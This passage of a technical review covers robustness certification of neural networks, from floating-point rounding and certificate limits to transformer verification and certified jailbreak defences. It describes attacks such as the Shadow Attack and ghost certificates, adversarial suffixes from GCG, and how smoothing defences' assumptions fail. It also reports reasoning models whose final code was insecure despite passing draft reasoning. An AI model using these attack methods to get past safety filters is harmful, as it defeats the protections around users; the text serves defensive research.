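Each check takes milliseconds, and the loss is small except on CIFAR-10. The loss is larger there mainly because CIFAR-10 inputs are very large relative to the certified radius, which makes the rounding allowance large too. Network size doesn't explain the difference, because a handwritten-character network with the same design lost only 1.16 percentage points.

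Other tools lose much more. GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly, has a single-precision mode that accounts for rounding, but on four of the five networks it certified at most 0.02 percent of test images as both correctly classified and robust.

Murray's certifier certifies nothing at 16 bits. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network adds n = 3,072 products, and with u = 2⁻¹¹ the factor n × u is 1.5, so the possible error is larger than the sum of the products' absolute values. The theory also doesn't yet cover specialised accelerators or fused operations, which combine several steps on a GPU.

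Another approach models the floating-point operations at the level of individual bits. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) does this by treating networks as C programs and applying general software verifiers. In one comparison, ESBMC solved 162 of 912 problems with no wrong answers. CBMC solved 371 but also reported 121 violations that did not exist.

**Exact rational arithmetic.** Fractions remove rounding completely, but their numerators and denominators can grow with every operation. Murray reports that computing the Lipschitz bounds for the CIFAR-10 network this way takes tens of hours. Murray's program, which uses double precision and adds a proved bound on the rounding error, took 19.5 seconds, and each layer's bound matched the exact calculation to about ten significant digits. Running the network itself in fractions would also close the gap between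 proof and deployment, but Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that offered this.

Fixed-point networks represent every number as a whole multiple of a set step size. Addition works like integer addition, which gives the same answer in any order unless a number grows too large to store. A verifier can therefore model the deployed network exactly. The main drawback is that developers have to convert the network, and a proof about the original doesn't automatically apply to the converted version. Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that researchers had studied robust training and verification much less for fixed-point networks than for ordinary ones.

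If every run adds the same numbers in the same order, the deployed network is a single well-defined function. Bound propagation can then be practically sound, but the verifier must reproduce every detail of the calculation. Fixing the order also slows the server, which can no longer choose the fastest order for each batch.

### Large models on varied hardware

Language model servers process many users' requests together in batches whose size changes constantly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that repeated runs gave identical results when the GPU model, software, number format, GPU routines and number of GPUs sharing the calculation stayed the same. Changing the batch size usually changed the results, so an answer can depend on how many other people are using the service.

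Batch-invariant routines remove this dependence by computing each result the same way at every batch size. The first version reduced the number of words generated per second by about 61.5 percent, and later work cut the loss to about 34 percent, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). The slowdown can also affect other users. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request requiring reproducible output slowed its whole batch by 56 percent. Some operations slow down far more, and matrix multiplication was up to 36.2 times slower in tests reported in *CoRun* (2026). That paper proposes padding batches to a fixed shape and keeping most of the ordinary fast routines.

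*Vosti* (2026) tested the reproducible modes of two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, and found mismatches in both. Its own system passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It also uses an automated prover to check that selected GPU routines give identical outputs under different conditions, which is stronger evidence than the comparisons alone.

*Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that two implementations can each be repeatable and still disagree, so reproducibility on one type of chip doesn't guarantee the same results on another. It proposes 8-bit integer arithmetic with scale factors that are powers of two. Integer sums don't depend on the order of addition, and multiplying a floating-point number by a power of two normally adds no rounding error because it changes only the exponent.

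*TAO* (2025) instead accepts small differences between machines. It checks whether a provider ran the right model by testing whether each operation's result lies within an allowed error range. This works across different vendors' hardware and lets providers keep the fast routines, but it can't settle cases where a difference within the allowed range changes the answer.

For large models on varied hardware, integer arithmetic is in principle the most suitable remedy, because different chips can add numbers in different orders and get identical sums. Every other operation in the model would need an equally exact definition. A fixed execution order is easier to adopt today for a provider with only one type of GPU. Rounding allowances would let providers keep their current hardware and software, but the existing allowances are too large at 16 bits to certify anything. Even a perfectly reproducible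 language model would need a proof of the property being guaranteed.

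## True certificates that promise less than readers assume

Suppose that the theorem, the code and the arithmetic behind a certificate are all correct, so no change smaller than e to one particular input can alter the prediction. To conclude from this that the system is safe, a reader needs at least six more premises:

1. The prediction for the original input is right.
2. The same answer is right for every other input in the ball.
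3. Every change that an attacker or the environment might make stays inside the ball.
4. The inputs that arrive in use also get certificates, or the system does something safe when they don't.
5. A right and stable prediction is enough to prevent harm.
6. Nobody altered the input before the certifier received it.

The certificate doesn't establish any of them, so each needs evidence of its own.

### Stable predictions can be wrong

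A wrong answer can have a large certified radius. Brau and colleagues write that certifying correctness would require knowing the true answer when the model runs, and that no current method comes close to providing it. Researchers can check a model's answers against the labels of a test set, but a user with a new image has no label to check against.

A prediction that is right for the original input may be wrong elsewhere in the ball. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested a digit classifier whose certified accuracy was 87 percent at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. They changed test digits by up to that amount to make them look like different digits, some with a program and some by hand, and asked people to label the results. People agreed on a new label for 37 percent of the program's images and 88 percent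 of the handmade ones. The classifier matched the human labels on 60 percent of the program's images and 12 percent of the handmade ones.

If someone can redraw a 3 as a 5 within the certified radius, the classifier has to keep answering 3, which is now wrong. A larger certified radius makes more of these errors unavoidable. The problem is less pressing for photographs, because a change of 8/255 per pixel rarely turns one object into another. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which researchers had achieved robustness at large radii. They expect the same trade-off in other tasks as robustness improves.

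### Changes that a norm ball leaves out

Shifting a white digit on a black background by one pixel can change pixels at the edges of its strokes from 0 to 1, the largest possible ℓ∞ change. Placing a white sticker of 5 by 5 pixels on a black area changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 5, but a smoothing certificate with σ = 0.25 covers a distance of only 0.95, even when all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label.

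Certified radii can be tiny even for changes that the norm measures well. An ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so changing every value by the same amount a produces a Euclidean change of about 388a. A certified radius of 0.5 therefore covers such changes only up to a = 0.0013, about a third of one brightness step. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that smoothing radii are typically smaller than imperceptible changes.

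Enlarging the certified ball can bring in images that belong to a different class. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which changed the image by a Euclidean distance of 19. They compared this with adding random noise of the same size to the original photograph. A ball large enough to include the noisy goldfinch also includes the pineapple. They prove that finding a distance measure without this flaw is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because such a measure would let one classify any image correctly by looking up its nearest labelled example.

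Certificates for text have the same difficulty. Brau and colleagues describe certificates that count edits to a sentence instead of changes in brightness, but deleting the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly every word.

An attacker also doesn't have to start from an existing input. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) describes an attack that generates digits from scratch. One of the classifiers it bypassed had certificates for 94.2 percent of the MNIST test images at radius 0.1. A generated digit can be more than 0.1 away from all of those images, and then none of the certificates covers it.

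### Inputs that arrive later

Certified accuracy on a test set gives a rough idea of how many similar inputs will get certificates, but not which ones. An attacker who can choose the input will look for one of the easiest to attack. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) points out that an average robustness figure gives no information about those inputs.

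The share of images verified as robust for one network may not carry over to a retrained copy. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten digit classifiers that differed only in their random seed, stopping each at 99.4 percent accuracy. They tried to verify 100 images per network at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007 and succeeded for 54.3 percent on average. The standard deviation between networks was 28.9 percentage points for this share, compared with 0.057 points for accuracy. Some of the spread may reflect the verifier's five-minute limit per image rather than differences in robustness.

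Le and Cao also checked whether networks that did well on the first 50 images did well on the other 50. For digits the correlation was at least 0.966, but for photographs of the Martian surface it fell as low as 0.311. They conclude that picking the best-scoring random seed may not help on new data. That is plausible, but the Martian result is weak evidence for it, because with ten networks the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.311 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8.

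One remedy is to certify each input when it arrives. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) argues that this is too slow for most practical systems. The objection holds for verifiers that search and for smoothing, which takes 110 seconds per image, but a network with a known Lipschitz constant certifies an input in a single run.

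The operator needs a plan for inputs without a certificate, such as sending them to a human reviewer. With a certified accuracy of 49 percent, up to 51 percent of images could need review even without an attack. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) shows that an attacker who tampers with training can plant a trigger that makes the certifier abstain on demand. The reviewers would then have to handle the system's full load.

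Certificates also don't cover what happens after the network produces its output. Even if a classifier labels a scan correctly and has a valid certificate, the hospital's software can attach the result to the wrong patient. For a chatbot, it is unclear how to write "honest" or "harmless" as a specification.

### Certificates for altered inputs

A certifier receives only the current input, so if an attacker has already changed an image, the certificate describes a ball around the changed image. In the worked network, an attacker can move the input from 0 to 0.501, where the margin is −1.1002 and the other class wins. The certifier then uses the Lipschitz constant of 2000.2 to certify the new answer to a radius of 1.1002/2000.2, or 0.00055. This certificate is true, but it doesn't show that the input started at 0.

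*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed that an attacker can deliberately produce such certificates with much larger radii. Its Shadow Attack makes 400 noisy copies of an image and searches for one change that leads the classifier to give most of the copies the same wrong label. A smoothing certifier gives a larger radius when more noisy copies receive the same label. The attack penalises rough texture, shifts in average colour and differences between the colour channels, so the change tends to look like soft light or shadow, but it puts no strict limit on the norm of the change.

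The table shows the average certified radii of natural images and of the altered, misclassified ones.

| Data | Noise σ | Natural images | Altered images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

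On CIFAR-10, an operator who trusted images with large radii would have favoured the altered images over the originals. The ImageNet results are mixed, but Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten wrong classes per image to save computation, and trying more might have produced larger radii.

The attack also worked on networks with deterministic certificates based on interval bounds. For eight large CIFAR-10 networks at radius 8/255, an average of 32.7 percent of the altered images received a wrong label and a certificate. By comparison, 28.8 percent of the natural images received the right label and a certificate.

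None of this contradicts a theorem. Suppose the natural image has a certified radius r and the altered image has a certified radius s for a different class. No input can belong to both classes, so the certified balls around the two images can't overlap, and the images must be at least r + s apart. The certificate for the natural image rules out only successful changes smaller than r, and the attacker made a larger one.

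In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025) altered an ImageNet photograph that had a certified radius of 0.40. The altered version had a certified radius of 1.23 for a wrong class. If both certificates are true, the images must be at least 1.63 apart, the sum of the two radii. The actual distance was 4, so both can be true. The Shadow Attack needed a change of 13.28 on the same photograph. Vo and colleagues needed a smaller change because they altered only the regions that mattered most to the classifier. They stress that their attack "does not invalidate the certificates produced".

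A certificate with a radius of 1.23 proves that nobody made the image by taking one that the classifier labels differently and changing it by less than 1.23. It can't rule out a larger change, even one that people would overlook.

### The position of Cullen and colleagues

In a 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues call this problem the paradox of "detection without distinction". A certifier can detect that no nearby input gets a different prediction, but it can't distinguish a clean input from an attacked one, because both can have certificates. People who hear that a system has "guaranteed" robustness may expect it to make that distinction and trust it more than they should.

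Better mathematics alone can't solve this, because a certifier that looks only at the image must give the same certificate to an attacker's image and a photograph with identical pixels. Telling the two apart requires outside information, such as a record of where the file came from.

Cullen and colleagues also object that practitioners have no clear criteria for choosing a certification scheme. Schemes differ in their norm, how much computation they need and whether their certificates can fail by chance, so a single ranking is hard to justify. Even within randomized smoothing, average certified radius, a popular metric, can mislead. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) reached the best average radius on CIFAR-10 without training for robustness on the full range of data.

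A classifier can have a higher average certified radius than another and still protect fewer images at the radius required. Suppose one classifier certifies half its images at 3.81σ and the rest not at all, while another certifies every image at 1.5σ. The first has the higher average, 1.9σ, but at a required radius of σ it protects only half as many images. Sun and colleagues recommend dropping the average and instead reporting how the base network's accuracy on noisy copies varies from image to image.

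Publishing certificates can also help attackers, according to an earlier paper from the same group. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) built an attack that always steps just beyond the certified radius, since there are no adversarial examples inside it. In the worked network, the certified radius at 0 is 0.5. A step 0.1 percent longer lands at 0.5005, inside the dip that the attack with fixed steps of 0.2 missed. The attack then uses the certified radius for the wrong answer, here 0.00005, to move back towards the original input while staying misclassified, and reaches 0.50045, the minimum adversarial distance. On real classifiers, the method found the smallest adversarial change 74 percent more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10 percent.

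The 2023 paper recommends keeping certificates and class probabilities confidential. Secrecy may help when the model is private, but anyone who has the weights can compute the certificates. The 2025 paper calls on certification researchers to work on three practical gaps: clean inputs can't be separated from attacked ones, there are no selection criteria, and the word "guaranteed" creates false expectations. The last is the easiest to fix because it requires only more careful wording.

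### A partial but permanent gain

Defenders of certification can accept all of this and still reply that a limited guarantee is better than none. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) asked whether researchers could end the "arms race" in which each new defence falls to a stronger attack. Their later paper, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, describes certified defences as provably robust against every attacker "in some family", which implies that there are attackers outside that family.

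The failures of uncertified defences are an argument for certificates. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, one team evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another broke all thirteen defences it examined from 2018 to 2020. A sound certificate can't fail in this way. *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (2021) calls its certification algorithm "unassailable" for this reason, but the algorithm is so slow that a defender can check only a limited number of points, and the paper finds a way around it by exploiting that limit.

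The gain lasts only while the network's weights stay fixed, because new weights need new certificates. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) observes that methods with meaningful guarantees for small models often don't scale to larger ones, which forces researchers into repeated rounds of work. Certification also reduces performance. According to Brau and colleagues, the best empirically defended CIFAR-10 classifier reaches 74 percent accuracy under attack, while the certified networks described earlier reached about 35 percent at radius 8/255.

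The reply successfully defends certificates for what they cover. Within the ball, they rule out any attack that relies on a small change, including attacks nobody has invented yet. But the reply doesn't address the objection from Cullen and colleagues that users infer the safety of a whole system from a fact about one ball.

### Rewriting a claim

Consider a sentence of a kind that is common in abstracts: "Our ImageNet classifier is guaranteed to be robust against adversarial attacks." If the classifier were the smoothed one that Cohen and colleagues tested, the evidence would support this version:

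> For 49 percent of the ImageNet test images, our network's majority vote over copies of the image with Gaussian noise added is correct, and no change to the image smaller than 0.5 in Euclidean norm alters the result. Each certificate has at most a 0.1 percent chance of being false. The guarantee covers the exact vote, not the network on its own or a vote over a few copies. It assumes exact arithmetic and an attacker who cannot change the noise, the weights or the code.

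A careful claim can be short. Raghunathan and colleagues state in their 2018 abstract that no attack changing each MNIST pixel by at most 0.1 can cause more than 35 percent test error. That sentence specifies the data, the permitted change and the maximum test error.

Extending the claim to new digits requires further assumptions, and the result holds only with a stated confidence. If the 35 percent covers all 10,000 MNIST test images, and new digits come from the same source, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard limit on sampling error) adds √(ln 20 / 20,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. With 95 percent confidence, attacks of that size would cause errors on at most 36.3 percent of new digits. This also assumes that nobody used the test images to train or choose the network, and that the attacker can alter the digits but not select them.

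## What has been proved about transformers and language models

Most of the verified networks described so far sort images into a few classes. Language models are transformers, which work on tokens (words or fragments of words). A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer includes a step called attention, which moves information between tokens and is the main obstacle to verification.

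An attention head computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head multiplies that token's query by each token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score for each key. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head outputs the weighted average of the values.

### Products of uncertain quantities

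In a ReLU network, a verifier multiplies uncertain numbers only by known weights. In attention, the query and the key both depend on the input, so the verifier has to multiply one uncertain number by another. If a query q and a key k both equal an input x between −1 and 1, their product is x², which lies between 0 and 1, but interval propagation treats q and k as unrelated and returns the range −1 to 1.

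Linear relaxation encloses the product between planes. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, start from an upper plane that earlier verifiers used. When q and k both lie between −1 and 1, it gives

qk ≤ q − k + 1.

This plane equals the product at three corners of the region, but at q = 1 and k = −1 its value is 3 and the product is −1. A second plane, −q + k + 1, is exact at that corner and 4 too high at the opposite corner. Taking the lower of the two planes everywhere would give a tighter bound, but the resulting surface has a fold, and the number of planes to track would grow exponentially through the layers.

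Liu and colleagues write the lower of two planes U₁ and U₂ as U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂). Replacing the ReLU with a sloped line gives a sound mixture of the two planes, and they tune the slope as α,β-CROWN does. On one-layer sentence classifiers, this certified about the same distances as the earlier method. On six-layer classifiers, it certified distances up to 3.6 times as large, which suggests that small losses in each product build up with depth.

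*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) proves that if a verifier knows only an interval for each attention score, the softmax-weighted average of the token values is lowest when each score is at the top or bottom of its interval. After sorting K tokens by value, the verifier has to check only K + 1 combinations of scores to find this minimum, which is the best lower bound any sound method can give from the intervals alone. For example, if two tokens have values 0 and 1 and their scores lie between −1 and 1, the lowest average is e⁻¹/(e + e⁻¹), or about 0.12.

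In a test on a small attention network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.03, the share of images certified rose from 20.3 to 77.8 percent. With all ten digits, it rose only from 0.1 to 1.2 percent.

In a separate test on artificial problems, the certified share fell from 18 percent with 4 tokens to 0.7 percent with 16, and to zero with 32 or more. Most of that fall probably happened because there was much less robustness to prove, rather than because the bounds became looser. Between 4 and 128 tokens, the lowest margin an attack found fell from 0.25 to 0.01, while the average gap between that margin and the proved bound grew only from 0.46 to 0.54.

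Rezazadeh and Davoodi attribute the difficulty of verifying transformers to the softmax, while Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, attributes it to the product of query and key. When the query is fixed, a program can find the exact worst case for one head in polynomial time. When the query also varies and each token ranges over a box, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens. The two papers' theorems are compatible. Given the score intervals, the softmax can be solved exactly, and the remaining looseness comes from information the intervals omit, such as how the scores and values vary together.

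Methods like CROWN bound one operation at a time and add up the worst cases, even when no single input produces all of them. Ataei's relaxation keeps track of how the operations are related, and its error shrinks with the square of the radius. On GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, its bounds were tighter than CROWN's on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty.

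### No global Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz certificate would avoid this search, but standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. To see why, suppose that each token is a single number that serves as its own query, key and value. Token A is at 0, token B is at s, and A attends to both. Both scores are 0, so A's output is s/2. If A moves slightly, its output changes at a rate of

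1/2 + s²/4.

The rate is 25.5 for s = 10 and 2,500.5 for s = 100. It has no upper limit, although a finite constant exists on any bounded region.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) changed the attention step, removed layer normalization (a step that rescales each token's vector) and limited the size of the weight matrices throughout training. With a Lipschitz bound below 10, their largest model, which had 145 million parameters, predicted internet text with 21 percent accuracy, compared with 39.4 percent for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to relax the limits until the bound reached 10²⁶⁴.

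A bound that large is true but too large to be useful. With a margin of 10, it would certify a radius of 10⁻²⁶³, far below the smallest positive number that single precision can store, which is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The model seems much more stable in practice than its bound implies. On one batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary model.

Another option is to remove attention. *LipShiFT* (2025) replaces it in an image classifier with a parameter-free shift operation with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The resulting network can be certified, but the result does not apply to models that use attention.

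### The largest verified transformers

The table lists some of the largest transformers for which work from 2025 and 2026 proved properties. The weight counts for the sentence classifiers are calculated from their layer sizes and leave out the word vectors.

| Transformer | Size | Inputs covered | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers in the 2026 competition | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | Every pixel changed by up to 1/255 | Same label |
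| TinyBERT, a compact language model | About 4.6 million weights in 4 layers | One word's vector moved slightly | Same sentiment |
| Sentence classifier of Liu and colleagues | About 9.4 million weights in 6 layers | One word's vector moved slightly | Same sentiment |
| GPT-2 small | One head at a time | Token vectors moved slightly | Limit on the head's output in one direction |
| Model of Newhouse and colleagues | 145 million parameters | All inputs | Output changes at most 10 times as much as input |

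The vision transformers have two or three layers, and their designers replaced layer normalization with a step that is easier to verify. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 properties. Ladner and colleagues also describe image generators with up to 68 million parameters, some of which are vision transformers. Those networks take only five numbers as input, so the region to cover is far smaller than for a photograph.

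The largest model in the table has the weakest property, a limit on how fast its output changes. This limit doesn't establish that any output is right or harmless, and the model predicts text poorly.

The results for sentences also depend on what counts as a small change. A ball around a word's vector contains infinitely many vectors that correspond to no word, and it may leave out a synonym whose vector is further away. A verifier could instead list the allowed substitutions, but if each word in a 20-word sentence has five synonyms, there are 6²⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, possible sentences. Ataei can solve the problem exactly for listed substitutions, but only for a single attention head.

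A chatbot writes open-ended replies rather than choosing from a short list of classes, so it also has no obvious margin. Someone first has to write a program that decides whether a reply is acceptable, and any proof is then about what that program accepts.

### Certified defences for prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The well-known Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) attack does this by adding a string of apparently meaningless characters to the request. Two defences from 2023 came with certificates against such additions.

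*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check. To defend against added endings of up to 20 tokens, the procedure erases the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to 20. It runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker has added an ending of up to 20 tokens, one of the shortened versions is the attacker's request without that ending. So if the filter flags the request on its own, no such ending can get it past the procedure.

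This argument is correct for any such ending, so the certified detection rate equals the filter's ordinary detection rate on harmful requests. On requests from AdvBench, a public collection, that rate was 92 percent with Llama 2 as the filter and 100 percent with a smaller model trained for the task. The proof doesn't cover a harmful request that the filter fails to recognize, and an attacker can look for one by rewording the request instead of adding to it.

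A filter that flagged everything would also have a certified detection rate of 100 percent, so the error rate on harmless prompts matters just as much. The procedure makes 21 checks, and any one of them can cause a false alarm. If each check had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the procedure would reject 19 percent of harmless prompts. In tests, it rejected 2 to 3 percent. Kumar's team trained the smaller filter on shortened versions of safe prompts, which helps reduce such errors.

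Covering more general attacks quickly requires too many checks to be practical. For a 100-token prompt, covering an added block of up to 20 tokens at any position takes about 2,000 checks. If the 20 tokens can be scattered anywhere, it takes more than 5 × 10²⁰. Kumar and colleagues also offer faster versions that check only some of the shortened prompts, but these have no certificate.

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted randomized smoothing to prompts. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and collects the model's replies. A separate judge labels each reply as a jailbreak or not, and the system returns a reply that agrees with the majority.

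The certificate assumes that an attack is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails whenever k or more characters of the attack string change. In one example, a 240-character prompt ends with a 100-character attack string. The defence changes 24 characters in each copy, and the attack fails if at least 8 of them are in the string. This happens in 86 percent of copies. With ten copies, the defence then succeeds with 99.9 percent probability.

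The probability calculation is correct, but the assumption concerns the attacker's string, which the defender doesn't control. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested it on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that it fails. As more characters changed, the attacks' success rate fell gradually instead of dropping to zero. For one type of change on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

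0.165e^(−0.112k) + 0.043,

which never falls below 4.3 percent for any k.

They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k characters have changed. In the example above, ε = 0.05 lowers the defense's guaranteed success rate only from 99.9 to 99.6 percent. But with ε = 0.6, which might describe an attack written in ordinary language that still works after many typos, the guarantee drops to about 24 percent.

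The value of ε comes from a curve fitted to known attacks. The curve describes their average behaviour, so a particular attack string could be much more resistant to the defence, and a new kind of attack could follow a different curve. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. Their certificate is therefore an estimate of how well the defence would work against attacks like those already measured.

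Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide a random selection of the user's tokens in each copy and take a vote on whether to refuse. They report that on Llama 3 this reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2 to 1.2 percent. They call the certificate deterministic, although it relies on random samples and holds only at a stated confidence level. There is also a more serious problem. The certificate allows an attacker to replace R tokens if

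p_A − p_B > 1 − 2P,

where p_A and p_B bound the vote shares of the winning and losing answers, and P is the chance that a copy contains none of the replaced tokens.

This condition doesn't guarantee a stable vote. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, each copy keeps five, and the model refuses all 1,000 sampled copies. At an error level of 0.001, p_A is 0.993 and p_B is 0.007, and the condition holds for R = 4. But only 6 of the 252 ways to keep five tokens leave out all four replaced tokens, so a model that complied whenever a copy contained a replaced token would comply on 98 percent of the copies. Under the usual worst-case argument, the right-hand side should be 2 − 2P, and with that correction the condition certifies no replacements in this example. The measured fall in attack success doesn't depend on the condition, so it remains useful as a test result.

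*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) proposes a two-stage scheme meant to reduce the loss of helpfulness, and gives a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences in general. Any such analysis still depends on an assumption about how the model responds to the altered copies of a prompt.

### Bounds on the probability of a bad reply

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses this to compute proved bounds on the probability that a reply to one prompt passes a check. The check can be any program that always gives the same verdict on the same reply, such as a toxicity classifier.

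BEAVER explores the possible replies as a tree, always continuing with the most likely unfinished branch. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3, or something else. After A, the reply ends with probability 0.9 and passes the check, which adds 0.54 to the lower bound. After B, it ends with probability 0.8 and fails, which takes 0.24 off the upper bound. After three runs of the model, the probability of passing is between 0.54 and 0.76. The gap of 0.22 is the total probability of the replies that BEAVER hasn't resolved yet.

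Wadhwa's team tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, all far larger than any transformer in the earlier table, but each proof covers a single prompt instead of a region of inputs. The team calls a prompt risky if the chance that a reply passes is below 90 percent and safe otherwise, so a "safe" prompt can still produce a bad reply up to one time in ten. The table shows the results for 300 prompts designed to elicit toxic text, with replies of at most 32 tokens. The last column is for a simpler verifier that samples replies and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones.

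| Model | Average bounds on passing | Risky | Safe | Undecided | Undecided by sampling verifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.684 to 0.908 | 54 | 142 | 104 | 158 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.031 to 0.317 | 281 | 1 | 18 | 248 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.004 to 0.394 | 262 | 0 | 38 | 268 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.566 to 0.786 | 93 | 74 | 133 | 232 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.022 to 0.237 | 279 | 1 | 20 | 266 |

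Overall, BEAVER certified prompts as risky 7.6 times as often as the sampling verifier did. But that verifier also requires certainty, so it is a poor proxy for ordinary statistical testing. If 10 percent or less of a prompt's replies were toxic, the chance of finding 15 or more toxic replies in a sample of 20 would be about one in 100 billion. Sampling 20 replies takes at most 640 runs of the model, compared with BEAVER's average of 511 for Llama-3.3-70B. For prompts that often lead to bad replies, a certain answer is therefore worth little more than a statistical one.

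The unresolved replies limit what BEAVER can prove about rare failures. On Llama-3.3-70B, its bounds were 0.215 apart on average, so it couldn't show that toxic replies were rarer than one in a thousand. A tester who sampled 3,000 replies and found no toxic ones could conclude with 95 percent confidence that they were that rare.

Longer replies make the problem much worse. In this test, BEAVER stopped exploring branches with a probability below 0.001. If each token in a 500-token reply had a probability of 0.95, the whole reply would have a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹². BEAVER would stop before reaching the end of such a reply, and almost all the probability would stay unresolved.

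The bounds also apply only to the tested weights and to sampling at the model's original probabilities, without the adjustments that many services make. They depend on computed probabilities, which can change slightly with hardware and batch size.

A single prompt is rarely what a developer cares about, so Wadhwa and colleagues combined BEAVER with random sampling of prompts. They paired ordinary requests with system prompts written to provoke bad behaviour, drew 300 pairs per task, and counted how many BEAVER certified as risky. A standard confidence interval then bounds the share of risky pairs in the whole collection. For leaking private email addresses, the share was at least 42 percent for every model, with 95 percent confidence. (The paper's introduction applies this figure to all three tasks, but its results give minimums as low as 27 percent for insecure code and 14 percent for toxicity.)

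This kind of certificate combines proof with statistical inference. BEAVER proves its verdict on each of the 300 pairs, but the result for the whole collection is inferred from that sample. The researchers also wrote the collection themselves, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use or every attack.

They also used BEAVER on two models that write out their reasoning before answering. In some cases, the reasoning contained draft code that passed the security check. In 22 percent of these cases for one model and 49 percent for the other, the final answer still had more than a 10 percent chance of being insecure. The test used only ten prompts per task, but the results are a clear reason not to judge an answer by the reasoning before it.

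### Compact proofs

BEAVER runs the model and examines its replies one by one. A proof could be much shorter if it used knowledge of how the model works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on very small transformers. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithm that a network's weights implement.

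The transformers had one attention layer and had to return the largest number in a list. For lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but this method cannot be used for a language model because it has far too many possible inputs.

The trained models solved the task by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying the number that received the most attention. A proof that uses this fact can cover many lists together by checking combinations of about three numbers at a time. The computation then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, which is only about 262,000 for a vocabulary of 64. This kind of proof certified an accuracy of about 95 percent, while the models' true accuracy was above 99 percent.

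Gross's team compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the model and usually gave looser bounds. For a given length, a more faithful explanation gave a tighter bound. Researchers can therefore use a proof's length and the tightness of its bound to measure how much of a network's behavior an explanation accounts for.

The main obstacle was noise in the weights. A short proof replaces the weights with a simple pattern and has to allow for whatever the pattern leaves out. Suppose that 1,000 leftover terms can each change the margin by up to 0.01 in either direction. If their signs are unrelated, they will typically add up to about 0.3. Unless the proof can rule out that they all have the same sign, it must allow for a change of 10. If the margin is 2, the proof fails even though the model is almost certainly right. The errors also compound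 when the model multiplies several approximated matrices.

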